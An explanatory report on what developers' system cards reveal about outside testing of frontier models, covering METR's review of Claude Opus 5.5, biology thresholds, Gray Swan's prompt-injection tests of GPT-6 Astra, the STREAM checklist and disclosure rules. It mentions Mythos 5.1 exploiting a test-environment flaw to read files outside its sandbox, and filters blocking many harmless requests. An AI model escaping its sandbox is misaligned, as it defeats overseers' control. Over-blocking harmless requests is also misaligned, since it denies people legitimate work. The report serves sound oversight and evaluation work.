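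A repeat would still need its own internet group for comparison, because its recruits may differ in skill from those in 2025 and its laboratory may be easier or harder to work in. A third group using the 2025 models, if developers still offered them, would help separate the effect of better models from that of people becoming more used to AI. Developers would also have to supply the new models without filters.

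Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, with several models in each, and using quicker tests for releases in between. During the eight weeks of the first trial, companies launched four new frontier models. His plan depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. They can do this for a model on their own servers, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

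## What developers' reports of outside testing tell a reader

The public learns about most outside testing from the developer's launch documents, because nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model. These documents often describe the testing in only a sentence or two. To judge such a description, a reader needs to know who tested the model, which version they had and for how long, what they tried, what they found, who paid, and whether the testers have published or confirmed the result themselves.

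### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), states that the model "was tested before release by external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR". That sentence does not specify what either organisation tested.

METR (2026) posted its own summary the same day, so readers can see what it tested. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It set the model five tasks, including a low-budget version of a well-known contest to train a small language model quickly.

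METR worked unpaid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which also appears in Anthropic's system card. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A reader can see from those few facts that METR's work has no bearing on biological weapons or child abuse imagery. The weak point is that Anthropic could propose changes to any part of METR's text, and readers can't see which changes it made. SecureBio, by comparison, lets a developer mark confidential business information for removal. Frontier Design's work is harder to judge because the announcement's claim gives only the organization's name.

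The summary that opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is easy to misread. It presents the findings on chemical and biological weapons just before those on AI research. After the latter, Anthropic writes that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". This refers only to the determination about AI research, and the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons has no such sentence, but someone skimming the page could easily think it covers both.

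### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold and CB-2 overlaps with its Critical threshold, but the wording differs enough that a model could reach one company's threshold and not the other's.

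Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its evidence on CB-2 included two automated tests, one on modelling and designing RNA sequences and one on predicting how well the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy would package its contents.

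Anthropic then assessed Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. It found that the two models differed only modestly across the tests, and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 5 in the same way, against the earlier Mythos 5.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning in *Claude Opus 5*, provided someone had confirmed that a cheaper and faster model would not change the answer. He also noticed that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needed stricter biological filters if Opus 5 did not. According to him, Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and over-engineers its tasks.

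Judging a new model by comparing it with an earlier one saves time, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over. Suppose Anthropic were 90% sure that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 and 95% sure that Opus 5.5 is no more dangerous. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%.

The thresholds are also a limited guide to a model's safeguards. Anthropic placed both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but it gave Opus 5 the same protections as the older Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for Fable 5.

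Those safeguards can change after launch, too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. The filters still barred work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Protection against real attackers did not necessarily fall by 85%, since most of the removed blocks may have been mistakes. But a test of the filters in June would not describe the product people were using in September.

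### Has an outsider confirmed that CB-2 was not reached?

No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 for Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1. METR's tests did not address that judgement. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that it ran most evaluations itself, and that outside evaluators tested versions with safety training, without it, or both. The chapters on AI research and hacking have separate headings for external testing, but the chapter on chemical and biological weapons does not. Outside specialists may still have helped with the manual tests described in that chapter.

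SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report comes closest, but it concerned Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update. An outsider's agreement with Anthropic in February therefore applied to a different model and an earlier version of the threshold.

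SecureBio has also helped write some of Anthropic's tests. *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial online index to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three of them: the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of long virology tasks developed with Deloitte and Signature Science, and a test of whether a model can get past DNA suppliers' safety checks. Good questions from an outside specialist strengthen Anthropic's evidence, but if Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the scores, the conclusion about CB-2 is still its own.

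Anthropic may well be right about CB-2, and government testers may have agreed with it in private, but a reader has only Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic has, however, published unfavorable findings from outsiders. The Mythos 5.1 card discloses that a testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

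### GPT-6 Astra

In the safety overview that opens the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company bases this claim on offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". The overview does not name the outside testers, describe their access or separate their findings from those of OpenAI's staff.

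The card's passage about Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, is much better. Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. It used 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions and a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. An estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

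These are the details given for each claim about outside testing:

| | METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | External jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI research ability | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to prompt injection |
| Tester | Named | Not named | Named |
| Access | 10 business days through an API | Not given | A version with safeguards on |
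| Method | Five tasks | Not given | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts at each scenario |
| Result | Consistent with Anthropic's finding | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, on internal and external evidence together | 8.5% success, compared with 27.0% |
| Funding | Unpaid | Not given | Not given |
| Tester's own account | On METR's website | None that a reader could look for | The card has OpenAI's account |
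| Covers biology or CSAM | Neither | Possibly biology | Neither |

OpenAI provides far more detail about its internal jailbreak tests, which do cover biology. It assembled a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and hacking. An attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra wrote half of them. OpenAI ran the prompts without the filters that protect the public product, and reports the share of attacks the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

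Another internal test let an attacking program adapt its approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate, since a model that refuses 99% of the time would refuse all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A reader can learn a good deal about how OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to biological requests, but almost nothing about what outside testers added.

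### Statements about child safety

Both system cards have child-safety passages that a reader could mistake for evidence about CSAM images. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 on its child-safety tests. Claude models produce only text, so the tests can measure how a model handles a conversation about abuse, but not whether an image model will depict it.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 measure whether Astra sets suitable limits when talking to a teenager, for example on sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. These tests don't measure how well Astra stops adults who want child abuse imagery.

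OpenAI also develops image and video models. In its public statement on child sexual exploitation, discussed in the section on American law, OpenAI describes red-teaming with CSAM as illegal in the United States, even when the material is simulated. A general assurance of child-safety testing from OpenAI therefore does not show that someone tried to generate CSAM and failed. The testing is more likely to have used lawful substitutes. The statement identifies a legal obstacle and contains no outside test result for a tester to confirm. Even so, Kale and colleagues compared published documents and found that OpenAI had disclosed more than most image-model developers.

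A developer could publish a checkable statement without breaking the law or helping offenders. For example, the developer could name an outside firm and report that the firm tested a particular version of an image model in June, with its filters on, and that 12 of 5,000 lawful proxy requests got through. The developer would also identify the proxy, disclose the firm's fee and link to the firm's own account. Readers would still have to decide how well the proxy represents CSAM, but they would know what the firm had tested.

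### Applying STREAM to the biological claims

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues designed STREAM to show readers what is missing from a developer's report. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, which are sets of questions or tasks that testers score the same way each time. Its checklist has 28 items in six groups, though some are alternatives. For example, a report should describe either the people who marked the answers or the AI model that did.

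Many readers will go no further than a system card's summary, so it is worth comparing the checklist with Anthropic's summary of the biological findings on Opus 5.5:

| STREAM group | What a report should include | What the Opus 5.5 summary includes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the scores that would point to it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer | The two thresholds, but no scores or sample |
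| Test construction | The number and type of questions, how experts set the marking scheme, and how reliable the marking was | None of this |
| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards active during the test, and the effort made to draw out its best work | The model's name only |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A statement that it differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 |
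| Baseline | How people did and who they were, or a reasoned alternative | Mythos 5.1 as the comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would disprove it, forecasts, time for review and any disagreements | The conclusion and a brief reason |

A summary can't include everything, and a fair grade would consider the whole card. The chemical and biological evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card take up about 16 pages. Still, the comparison shows how little the headline claim, "Not CB-2", establishes by itself. A reader who wants to challenge that conclusion has to find the scores and the list of disqualifying weaknesses elsewhere.

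The items on elicitation need particular care because, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, a model can look less dangerous than it is if the developer reports only results obtained with safeguards in place. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the model in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having none. Anthropic also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. A low biology score from a version with safeguards could reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

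Small changes to a test can also matter. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 report, in which the company made a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not compare the scores with published ones unless OpenAI explained the change.

OpenAI's biological jailbreak tests of Astra measure safeguards, so they fall outside STREAM's main scope, but the questions on its checklist are still useful. OpenAI explains how it produced the prompts, which protections it removed and how it scored the answers. The overview gives almost none of the information on the checklist for the "external" jailbreak testing.

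STREAM grades how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test. Its checklist also has no item on who paid the tester, who chose the questions or whether the tester could publish. AEF-1 covers those matters, so a reader needs both standards. Four of STREAM's eight authors worked at SecureBio or METR, which do this kind of testing and might benefit from greater demand for it. The criteria therefore deserve a close look, though most are ordinary requirements for reporting an experiment.

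### What it means to hear nothing

Even a well-written report helps only if someone publishes it. Suppose, for example, that developers are about to release 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. An outside test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it produces 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms.

If every warning becomes public, the 760 models without one will be 720 safe models and 40 dangerous ones that the test missed. A model in this group has a 40/760, or about 5%, chance of being dangerous, so a reader who finds no warning about a model has good reason to think it is safe.

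Now suppose that only a quarter of the warnings become public, and readers can't tell a clean result from a hidden warning. The public sees warnings about 40 of the dangerous models and 20 of the safe ones. That leaves 160 dangerous and 780 safe models with no public warning, so the chance that one of these models is dangerous is 160/940, or about 17%. The test is as accurate as before, but it has lost most of its value to the public.

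| Share of warnings published | Dangerous models with no public warning | Safe models with no public warning | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Half | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| A quarter | 160 | 780 | 17% |
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In general, if *r* is the share of warnings published, the chance of danger after hearing nothing is

0.2(1 − 0.8*r*) / [0.2(1 − 0.8*r*) + 0.8(1 − 0.1*r*)]

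This assumes that developers withhold correct warnings and false alarms equally often. They might withhold correct warnings more often, because a false alarm is easier to explain away. If they published every false alarm but only a tenth of the correct warnings, 184 dangerous and 720 safe models would have no published warning. The chance that one of these models was dangerous would be just over 20%, so the absence of a warning would not reassure a reader.

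The best remedy is to announce each test before anyone knows the result. Suppose that developers announce every test and publish every clean result, but still publish only a quarter of the warnings. A reader can then infer that any missing result was a warning. Of the 180 models whose results never appear, 120 are dangerous, so a reader should assume that each has a 67% chance of being dangerous. Developers who had to announce every test would therefore gain very little by hiding a warning.

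An outside tester with a firm right to publish has a similar effect. METR's summary of Opus 5.5 and any report SecureBio publishes itself give readers an explicit result, so they don't have to interpret a silence. Readers don't know who did the external jailbreak testing claimed for Astra, so they can't notice if that tester's report is missing.

### Why the reports are short

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of their reports. Security concerns justify keeping test questions private, and companies have trade secrets to protect, such as the methods they use to get the best performance from a model.

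McCaslin and colleagues note that companies produce these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that staff and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. This pressure can cause mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs. It recorded the correction in a public change log, as developers should.

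None of these reasons applies to the basic facts about an outside test. In a few sentences, METR disclosed what access it had, what it examined, that it was not paid, and what editing rights Anthropic had, without revealing anything dangerous or commercially valuable. A developer might prefer to keep the size of a fee private, but it could still say whether it paid one. Naming a tester may be harder when a government body has asked for secrecy, but the developer could still say that a government body tested the model and that the test covered biology.

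If a detail really is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Similarly, when SecureBio removes something from one of its own reports, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

Anthropic could use this approach for CB-2. It may not want to publish exactly where Mythos 5.1 falls short of a rare expert, since that would also show where the model does not fall short. An outside virologist could read the full evidence and state whether it supports the conclusion.

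### Laws that could make claims checkable

Voluntary disclosure leaves the choice to the company, and until recently nothing required developers to use outside testers, though that is starting to change. Anthropic uses external evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, the latter through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

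Developers sign the EU Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Every signatory must assess four risks, which include chemical and biological weapons but not CSAM. The commitment therefore covers CSAM only if a developer identifies it as a systemic risk of its model. The fullest reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

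California's transparency law requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes help with biological weapons. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The disclosure requirement would not cover child sexual abuse material, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large financial losses from a single incident.

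Audits in Illinois are due to begin in 2028, too late to support any claim in 2026 system cards, and California adopted a law on AI auditors in 2026. According to SecureBio, Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval. For biological claims, a reader who sees "independently audited" should check whether the auditor examined the tests themselves or only confirmed that the company had followed its own policy, which could be weak.

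A state audit law would not lift the federal ban on generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so an auditor could lawfully do little more than inspect or repeat a developer's proxy tests and filter checks.
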